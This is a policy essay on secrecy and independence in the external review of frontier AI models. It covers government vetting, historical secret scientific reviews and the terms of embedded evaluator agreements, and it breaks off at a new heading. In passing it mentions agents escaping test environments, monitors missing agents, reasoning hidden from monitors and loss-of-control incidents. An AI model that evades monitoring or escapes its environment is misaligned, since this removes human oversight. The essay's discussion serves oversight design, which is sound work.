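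He conceded that openness would let hostile groups learn some things sooner and would leave the decisions with the same small group. He had once opposed it because he thought it would speed up rivals, but he changed his mind after concluding that they would race anyway and that China would find out through spying. He compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program of the Second World War, which was more successful at keeping its secrets from Congress than from Stalin.

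Kokotajlo's forecast about outside experts looks partly wrong, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators work inside the company. But the five embedded reviews described earlier had only eighteen places, fewer than the few dozen he mentions. The ten thousand researchers he mentions would also see less than those eighteen evaluators did, because they could test a model's behaviour but couldn't read its training records or ask the staff about an incident.

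Small secret groups working on nuclear weapons have made both correct and mistaken predictions. Before the first atomic test, as Kokotajlo recounts, Manhattan Project physicists worked out whether it might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. In March 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. More reviewers might have questioned the assumption, but we can't know.

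### What secrecy protects

Some secrets about AI models deserve protection. A test of hacking skill may use real software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing the results would tell criminals where to look. Developers who know a test's exact questions can train a model to answer them. Companies may also refuse to share unreleased models if the government can't keep their technical details confidential.

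On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon took 25 years of unclassified reports on weapons tests off its public website. It said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered, individually harmless facts into detailed accounts of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that hiding malfunctions could lead to the deaths of service members. The Pentagon had also cut its testing office from 126 staff to 30, which left fewer people to find problems when outsiders could no longer read about them on the site.

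The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules of a review, the reviewers' names and financial ties, and how many reviewers objected. This information is of little use to a foreign hacker, but the public needs it to judge whether a review was independent.

### How secret is the government's review of frontier AI?

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, was fairly open about its work until spring 2026. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that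 the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website within a week.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that moved much of the authority to the security agencies. It sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They also work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

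Days later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. It had still not resumed publishing in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

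The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The companies under review therefore knew more about its rules than independent experts who might have wanted to criticise those rules.

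In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the framework with only the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage and make it harder for Congress to write good laws. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress.

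Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, had already sued four federal bodies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the review. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

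Officials withheld the seven-page framework partly under a national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. A White House spokesperson had earlier defended keeping even unclassified material private, in a comment quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Another 28 of the records were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. Officials said they had drawn the names from confidential customer lists. That could justify withholding the names, but it doesn't explain withholding the criteria for choosing them. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

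The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The NSA also has its own interest in what these models can do, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones. A model that is dangerous when criminals use it may be valuable to the agency.

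The Pentagon, which grants clearances, also has an interest. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. An expert with a Pentagon clearance who defended an Anthropic model would be contradicting the department that granted the clearance. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) warned in May that a review by intelligence officials, designed with the industry, would not be independent. She proposed a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits that would publish its methods and results.

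### Executives in uniform

Some people work for an AI company and the government at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on using new technology, and they were to serve about 120 hours a year. Army officers generally need at least a secret clearance, the middle of the three main levels.

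The Army said the four would not work on projects involving their employers or share information with them. Federal law also bars reserve officers on duty, like other officials, from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. Even so, the appointments soon looked awkward. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and by early August the Army had signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion with Palantir. There is no public evidence that Weil or Sankar had any part in these deals.

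A ban on sharing documents is easier to enforce than a ban on using what one has learned. An executive who knows which weaknesses worry the Army may design a product to address them without telling anyone why. The four were not appointed to judge whether models are safe, and a clearance or military rank doesn't remove the conflicts that would disqualify an AI company's executive from judging that.

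Paul Nakasone ran the NSA until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that June. His experience helps the committee understand cyberattacks and foreign spies. But his former agency now decides whether to classify OpenAI's models as covered models, and each side may be reluctant to embarrass the other. A second committee member with the same access to classified information who had never worked at the agency could check his judgement.

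### The secret report on the hydrogen bomb

In autumn 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and most of its nine members had worked on the wartime atomic bomb. Eight members met from 28 to 30 October. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight advised against it.

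They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop the bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response to a proposal that both countries give it up. The committee attached both opinions to its report, each with its signers' names. A reader who saw only the eight-to-nil vote would have missed this disagreement, which mattered a great deal for what Truman should say to Stalin.

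Even this careful record was incomplete, because neither opinion reflected the view of the ninth member, Glenn Seaborg. He was abroad and had written to Oppenheimer that he couldn't conclude the country should hold back.

The committee had asked the government to declassify enough about the bomb for a public statement of policy. Instead, the public first heard of the work when Senator Edwin Johnson let it slip on television on 1 November 1949. President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the bomb would continue. The committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s, so voters and most scientists couldn't weigh its reasons. When the physicist Hans Bethe criticised the bomb in *Scientific American* that spring, the commission demanded cuts and had 3,000 printed copies burned, although Bethe said the information was already public.

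Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb with full access, told the Soviet Union about early ideas for the hydrogen bomb. The great damage he did gave officials good reason to fear clearing more experts. But secrecy also kept the American public from discussing the project until years after the Soviet government had learned of it. Truman might have made the same decision after an open debate, since the Soviet test had put him under heavy pressure from Congress and the military.

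Oppenheimer later lost his clearance. The charges against him in December 1953 included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past Communist associations. The commission ruled against him by four votes to one in June 1954, one day before his consulting contract was due to end. The majority said it based the ruling on his character and associations, not his advice. The case still showed other cleared scientists that officials might use unwelcome advice against them years later. The Energy Department cancelled the ruling in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

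### How JASON stayed independent

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly university professors, that began advising the American government in 1960. Most members have top-secret clearances. They usually spend part of the summer together working on questions from defence, intelligence and energy agencies, then go back to their universities. If an agency stopped hiring JASON, the professors would still have their main jobs.

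JASON also chooses its own members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted it to accept three members the agency had picked. JASON refused, DARPA ended the contract, and the group found another sponsor within the Pentagon. In 2019 the Pentagon cancelled the group's contract, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons stepped in so the work could continue. The group survived both disputes because more than one part of the government wanted its advice.

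Its 1995 study of nuclear testing shows how secret work can inform a public decision. The panel included academics and veteran weapons designers, so it had inside knowledge without leaving the conclusion to people whose laboratories depended on testing. It found that the United States could keep its existing weapons reliable without nuclear explosions, and it published an unclassified summary. That August, President Clinton announced his support for a complete ban on tests.

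JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, doesn't always have its advice made public. A 1967 JASON study by four scientists argued against using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam and stayed secret until 2003. The agencies that sponsor JASON also choose most of the questions it studies. A similar group for AI would need several sponsors, the right to start its own studies, and a rule against members with large AI shareholdings or consulting fees. AI professors are more likely than most physicists to have such shareholdings or fees.

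### Four ways to widen the pool

The table compares four ways to let more experts contribute to a secret review.

| Measure | Who could take part | What they could see | What they could say publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear experts in advance | Mostly American citizens | Whatever officials decide they need | Unclassified opinions |
| Use a sponsor with no stake | Mostly American citizens, including critics of the agency | More, if the sponsor can demand documents | More, if the sponsor can publish dissent |
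| Open secure reading rooms | Cleared people, or approved outsiders if the papers are unclassified | Only the papers in the room | Unclassified opinions |
| Publish summaries with dissent | Anyone | The main reasons and disagreements, without secret details | Anything in the summary |

Clearing experts in advance mainly saves time. A top-secret investigation can take many months, while the June order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. An agency that starts looking for experts when the model arrives will have to use people it has already cleared. The Department of Homeland Security has long sponsored clearances for people who run private infrastructure, so the government could do the same for AI experts at universities. It should clear them before it knows which company's model they will review, so that officials find it harder to pick experts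 to get a particular verdict.

A different sponsor could reduce the agencies' control over who takes part. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and would be well placed to resist pressure from companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. But under the proposal the Pentagon would appoint the centres, and the laboratories it names depend heavily on Pentagon money, so they would be badly placed to contradict the Pentagon.

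The National Academies or GAO, the audit office of Congress, would be more independent of the agencies, but neither could fully escape the agencies' control over documents. Earlier in 2026, defence officials blocked the public release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter by labelling it controlled information, according to The Straits Times. Congress would have to give the sponsor a legal right to see the evidence and to publish an unclassified conclusion.

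Secure reading rooms suit documents that are too sensitive to email. Readers still need a clearance if the papers are classified, and the arrangement can leave them unable to tell others what worries them. For years, members of Congress could go to a guarded room to read 28 secret pages about possible Saudi links to the September 11 attacks. Several who read the pages called for their release but couldn't tell voters what was in them. The government published most of the text in 2016.

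An unclassified summary reaches the most people, but a bad one can mislead them. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrote a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons. The State Department's analysts dissented, finding no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. The version published that month left out their dissent and many other caveats. The government released the dissent in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

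*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a way to protect dissenters inside a secret government project. A technical employee could raise a concern through a representative, who would keep the employee's name private, and the project would have to resolve the concern, not just record it. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. Dissent would then have more force than the advice of the 1949 committee, which Truman could ignore.

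The government should first release summaries that include dissent, because it can start doing so without clearing anyone new. Each summary should give the question, the number of reviewers on each side, the reviewers' ties to companies and agencies, and the main reasons that officials can safely release. Dissenters should approve the wording of their own opinions, and officials should have a fixed deadline for removing secrets. The government should then clear a larger group of experts through several sponsors, including at least one outside the Pentagon and the White House. Clearing more people increases the risk of a leak, but many of them could work on the unclassified parts and never see the most dangerous details.

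## How can outside evaluators stay independent of the company that lets them in?

Evaluators who work inside an AI company depend on it much as cleared experts depend on a government agency. The company can choose the evaluators, pay them, limit what they see, edit what they publish and end their access. Strong rights in one area don't make up for weak rights in another. For example, METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without permission, but it can only report on what Anthropic lets it examine.

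### The pledges of September 2026 and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Charnock and colleagues quote him as "unilaterally committing" to the plan, meaning Anthropic would go ahead whatever its rivals did. According to Reuters, Amodei also wanted evaluators to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access, and a few days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

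The table compares three arrangements that the companies have announced since then.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which often approves individual team members too |
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR takes no company money; Apollo normally charges clients |
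| Other ties | A joint business group selling services built on Claude | METR accepts free tokens from AI companies | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled in September | Comparable to that of Anthropic's risk staff, with three exceptions | Selected models, records and staff, on different terms for each |
| Publication | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may criticise | Redactions, plus limits on using what staff say |
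| Duration | Investment planned over five years | Ongoing | Fixed terms for Apollo and Transluce |

The Accenture column is the least certain. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still unsettled and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Who picks the evaluator

A company that picks its own evaluator can get a favourable review without putting pressure on anyone. Suppose five competent evaluators differ in strictness, and their chances of objecting to a particular model are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. An evaluator drawn at random would have a 30% chance of objecting. A company that knew their reputations could hire the most lenient one and cut that chance to 10%.

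More evaluators would make this kind of shopping easier, because a larger market is more likely to include a very lenient firm. Accreditation can remove the worst firms. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. But a company could still hire the most lenient firm on the approved list.

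Arbitration services choose someone both sides can accept by sending each party the same list of candidates and letting it strike out the names it most dislikes. In the example, the company would strike the evaluator with a 50% chance of objecting, and a representative of the public would strike the one with a 10% chance. A random draw from the other three would bring the average chance of an objection back to 30%.

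The companies have a reasonable argument for keeping some say over who evaluates them, because evaluators will see secrets that are very valuable to rivals. A right to reject candidates on stated security grounds would address that concern. OpenAI has a broader power to approve each researcher, according to Mother Jones. It could use this power to exclude someone for being too critical, and nobody outside the company would know.

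### What evaluators may see

METR has the best access of the evaluators in the table. Its six staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. The architecture could matter for safety because some designs would let a model reason without writing out its thoughts, which would make its reasoning harder to monitor.

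OpenAI promised its four assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in an announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will see selected unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour, but OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment.

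Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz added in thezvi that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomed the projects because the assessors are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

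The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also see the terms as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that evaluators were bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why those talks were happening at all, given what Altman had promised.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A pilot can reasonably start small. But an employee who couldn't use Slack and needed permission to talk to most colleagues would struggle to do their job, so Altman's phrase doesn't describe what OpenAI has offered.

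The strictest limits in Apollo's agreement concern conversations with staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can ask OpenAI to approve more people. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo could check the records it has for the test results. If those didn't settle the matter, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and OpenAI might guess from the question who had talked. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions, but it couldn't publish the employee's account.

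Such accounts call for caution because employees can misremember, and an evaluator's report could end up as evidence in court. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But an evaluator can check a claim without giving the company a say over it. The agreement could let Apollo publish a claim that two employees support separately, alongside OpenAI's reply. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026), a Reuters story published by NDTV. Such interviews would also make it harder for managers to identify a source.

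Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. One person familiar with their talks told Reuters about two measures under discussion. Company employees would watch the evaluators at work, and anyone embedded at one company couldn't work at another at the same time. An observer might be harmless while an evaluator reads code, but would discourage frank answers in an interview. The ban on working for both companies seems reasonable for individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between the two, and would then depend on one company for its most important work.

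Evaluators can themselves reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's staff. Companies still have some reason for concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

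The law doesn't yet settle how much access is enough. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out in January that it doesn't specify what this means. In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose a better rule, under which evaluators would get whatever they request unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. If evaluators also published the number of refusals, outsiders could see which companies refused most often.

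### Who controls publication

In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI described limits on what outside evaluators could publish. They could publish freely about tests they had run independently on a released model, but they needed approval to publish work done before release or had to keep it confidential. OpenAI also had the final say over which parts of their reports appeared in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models.

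The pledges of September 2026 seemed to offer evaluators much more freedom, but two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's position had shifted in its talks with some evaluators.

Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

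The sources who described the talks were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell exactly what each company asked for. Reuters saw one existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a contract, the company's control over a report depends on how broadly it can define "confidential". Another person familiar with the companies' past dealings said that valuable trade secrets often overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risks.

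Anthropic has since set up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, and those in the third also get access like an employee's. This lets Anthropic build trust gradually, but it gives first-tier evaluators a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic decides who moves up. Fixed criteria for promotion, such as a year without a leak, would weaken that incentive.

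METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Even a limited right to redact can let a company hide a lot, as Anthropic's cuts to a separate METR report in November showed.

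Apollo has similar formal protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom because it can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

Evaluators can mark which of their conclusions readers have to take on trust. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers tried to indicate wherever non-public evidence had influenced their conclusions. They had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its risk report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving boards, and sometimes regulators, the full report when the public gets a redacted one. Someone besides the company's managers could then check whether the redactions hid anything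 important.

### Who can end the arrangement

Evaluators who want another invitation may soften a report even if nobody can veto it. After OpenAI commented on the draft of the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that, apart from redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report. Other evaluators probably feel the same pressure.

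Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. A bank can't remove those examiners because they have a legal right to be there, which METR lacks. Amodei made his commitment unilaterally, so Anthropic could presumably withdraw it the same way, and the Reuters account of METR's terms, published on NDTV, mentions no notice period. Apollo has four months at OpenAI and Transluce has six weeks, after which OpenAI can decide whether to have them back.

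A longer contract that the company could end only for a serious breach, such as a leak, would let evaluators deliver bad news with less fear of losing access. The company should also have to explain any dismissal publicly. When an American listed company dismisses the firm that audits its accounts, it must report the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. It must also ask the auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's statements. Anthropic has had to follow these rules for its financial auditor since listing its shares in November. It could promise to do the same for METR.

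A drawback of long contracts is that evaluators and company staff who share an office for years may become friends. For this reason, American law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years, though the audit firm can stay. While there are so few AI evaluators, rotating individuals works better than rotating organisations. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic every year, each would serve for three years, and four people who already knew the company's systems would remain after each change.

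### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent and there is no established alternative. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which for Anthropic would average at least $200 million a year. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

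An evaluator that hopes to keep its client has a financial reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on its findings. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a company and hopes to renew the contract for four more years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points would cost it an average of $6 million (0.30 × 4 × $5 million). A five-year contract that the company couldn't cancel or renew would remove that cost, and the company would still pay for the evaluations.

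Accenture's larger problem is that it does other business with Anthropic, and a long contract wouldn't solve that. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Suppose that business brings Accenture $500 million a year (an invented figure) and a damning safety report would reduce it by 2%. Accenture would lose $10 million a year, whoever had paid for the evaluation. Accenture's unit Faculty leads the evaluation work, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, has said that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. Faculty's staff may well intend to be strict, but their parent company has a stake in Claude's sales.

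An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have to please a client. METR uses its own funds at Anthropic, and its donors can't reward it with consulting work. But some of those donors were early investors in Anthropic, and donors can lose interest. A regulator can't require every developer to undergo an audit that depends on donations. The company also still controls the terms of a free evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes this control one of its main objections to current practice. Its four authors all belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they may benefit if governments adopt a different system.

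In a voluntary pooled fund, several companies contribute and someone else chooses the evaluators. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of more than $10 million, with help from philanthropists, for independent research on AI safety. A pool stops an evaluator from depending on one client's fees. But any company can stop contributing, and if the companies control the fund's board, evaluators will be wary of reporting findings that would hurt the whole industry.

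A levy makes the payments compulsory. A 0.1% levy on AI developers with combined annual revenue of $200 billion would raise $200 million a year, as much as Anthropic's planned annual spending. Companies would have no say over who received the money, and a developer that disliked a report couldn't withhold its share.

American banking shows how a levy can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid fees to the agencies that supervised them, and some could choose their supervisor by changing the type of licence they held. Washington Mutual supplied up to 15% of the revenue of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation found that the agency had repeatedly identified problems at the bank without forcing it to fix them. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, and Congress abolished the agency two years later. An AI levy should therefore go to a fund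 that companies can't leave for a more lenient one.

Governments could also assign the auditors, which was one of the reforms that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. This would stop companies from picking lenient evaluators, which a levy alone wouldn't do. But it would also give the government more power, and an administration that removed CAISI's new head over his work for Anthropic might assign auditors to reward or punish particular companies.

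A levy combined with random assignment from an accredited list seems the best long-term arrangement, because officials would decide who qualifies but not who reviews which company. It would need enough accredited evaluators to make the assignment hard to predict, and a way to exclude any who have a conflict of interest with the company under review. Until then, direct payment is acceptable if the contract is long, the company can't cancel it over a bad report, and the evaluator sells the company nothing else.

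### Proposed standards

Hinton and other researchers signed an open letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the partnership. One of the letter's three minimum conditions is that an evaluator has no other significant business with the company. Accenture appears not to meet this condition because of its joint business group, a conflict that *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, pointed out. More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October.

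The letter's condition that AI companies not own or govern evaluators nearly became relevant at OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it reviews has a reason to please it, so contracts should also ban takeover talks during a review and for some time afterwards. The letter's ban on rewards that depend on the findings rules out a bonus for a favourable verdict, but an evaluator can still hope for a renewed contract, which could be worth more.

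The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and what it discloses. Charnock and colleagues note that the forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined conditions that would make them credible. A shared standard helps evaluators bargain. An evaluator that rejects bad terms alone may lose the work to a less demanding competitor, but if every good evaluator rejects the same terms, the company has to improve its offer. The standard is voluntary, so this works only while evaluators follow it.

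Charnock and colleagues propose the most detailed terms. They want evaluators to work inside companies continuously, investigate serious incidents, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Companies could comment on a draft and redact sensitive information, but evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. The paper also suggests cooling-off periods to stop people taking secrets to a rival.

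The proposed escalation plan lets an evaluator take a warning further if a company ignores it. Suppose an evaluator finds that OpenAI's monitoring misses a group of powerful agents. The evaluator would first tell a senior safety employee the company had made accountable for responding. If the problem was serious or nobody fixed it, the evaluator would go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The next public report would list any recommendations the company hadn't addressed, and the company would have to publish its plans for dealing with the findings.

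Charnock and colleagues defer escalation to a government body until embedded assessments have matured. Evaluators may need that route sooner, because they can't safely publish some of the worst findings. Describing an unfixed flaw that let agents escape their test environment, for example, could help someone exploit it. If the company's board won't act on such a finding, an evaluator has little leverage unless it can tell an official with the power to intervene.

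### The White House Accord and state audit laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding".

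The Accord includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but, as Reuters noted in October, doesn't specify how the reviews should work. It leaves open what makes an auditor independent, what the auditor may see and whether the findings will be made public. A company could apparently meet the deadline by hiring a firm that already sells it other services and keeping the report private. OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord, but those agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place.

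Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires yearly compliance audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The company still chooses the auditor. A compliance audit may also fail to catch a dangerous model, since a developer could follow every procedure it had published and still release one.

California has focused on vetting auditors. Kalkar and colleagues explain that SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply to a state agency to be designated as independent verification organisations. Applicants must demonstrate their expertise, independence and methods, and organisations that want to act in this role need the designation by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 813 doesn't require developers to get an evaluation, but Illinois does require audits.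 A developer could serve both states' aims by choosing a California-approved organisation for its Illinois audit, if the organisation also met Illinois's requirements.

Connecticut has come closer to having the state choose auditors. A law passed in May 2026 set up a pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. Licensing would give a federal agency power over whether evaluators stay in business, so the bill would need to protect them from losing a licence over an unwelcome finding.

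The Illinois audits and California's designation rules are more than a year away, so the contracts that companies sign this month will largely determine how independent the first auditors are. Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates to save drafting time. A public template would also let outsiders see where a company had negotiated weaker terms. When lawmakers write later rules, they may well copy the terms that have become normal.

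## How many reviewers are needed, and how different must they be?

METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo will have six at OpenAI. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the lab's documents. Security companies gain when AI developers buy more audits, but his worry about reading time is reasonable.

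Adding reviewers can make their combined judgement more accurate, and it raises the chance that one of them will notice a flaw the others missed. If the reviewers think alike, their combined judgement stops improving after the first few people. The search for flaws can keep improving with dozens of reviewers, provided they don't all overlook the same things.

### When a majority is more accurate than its members

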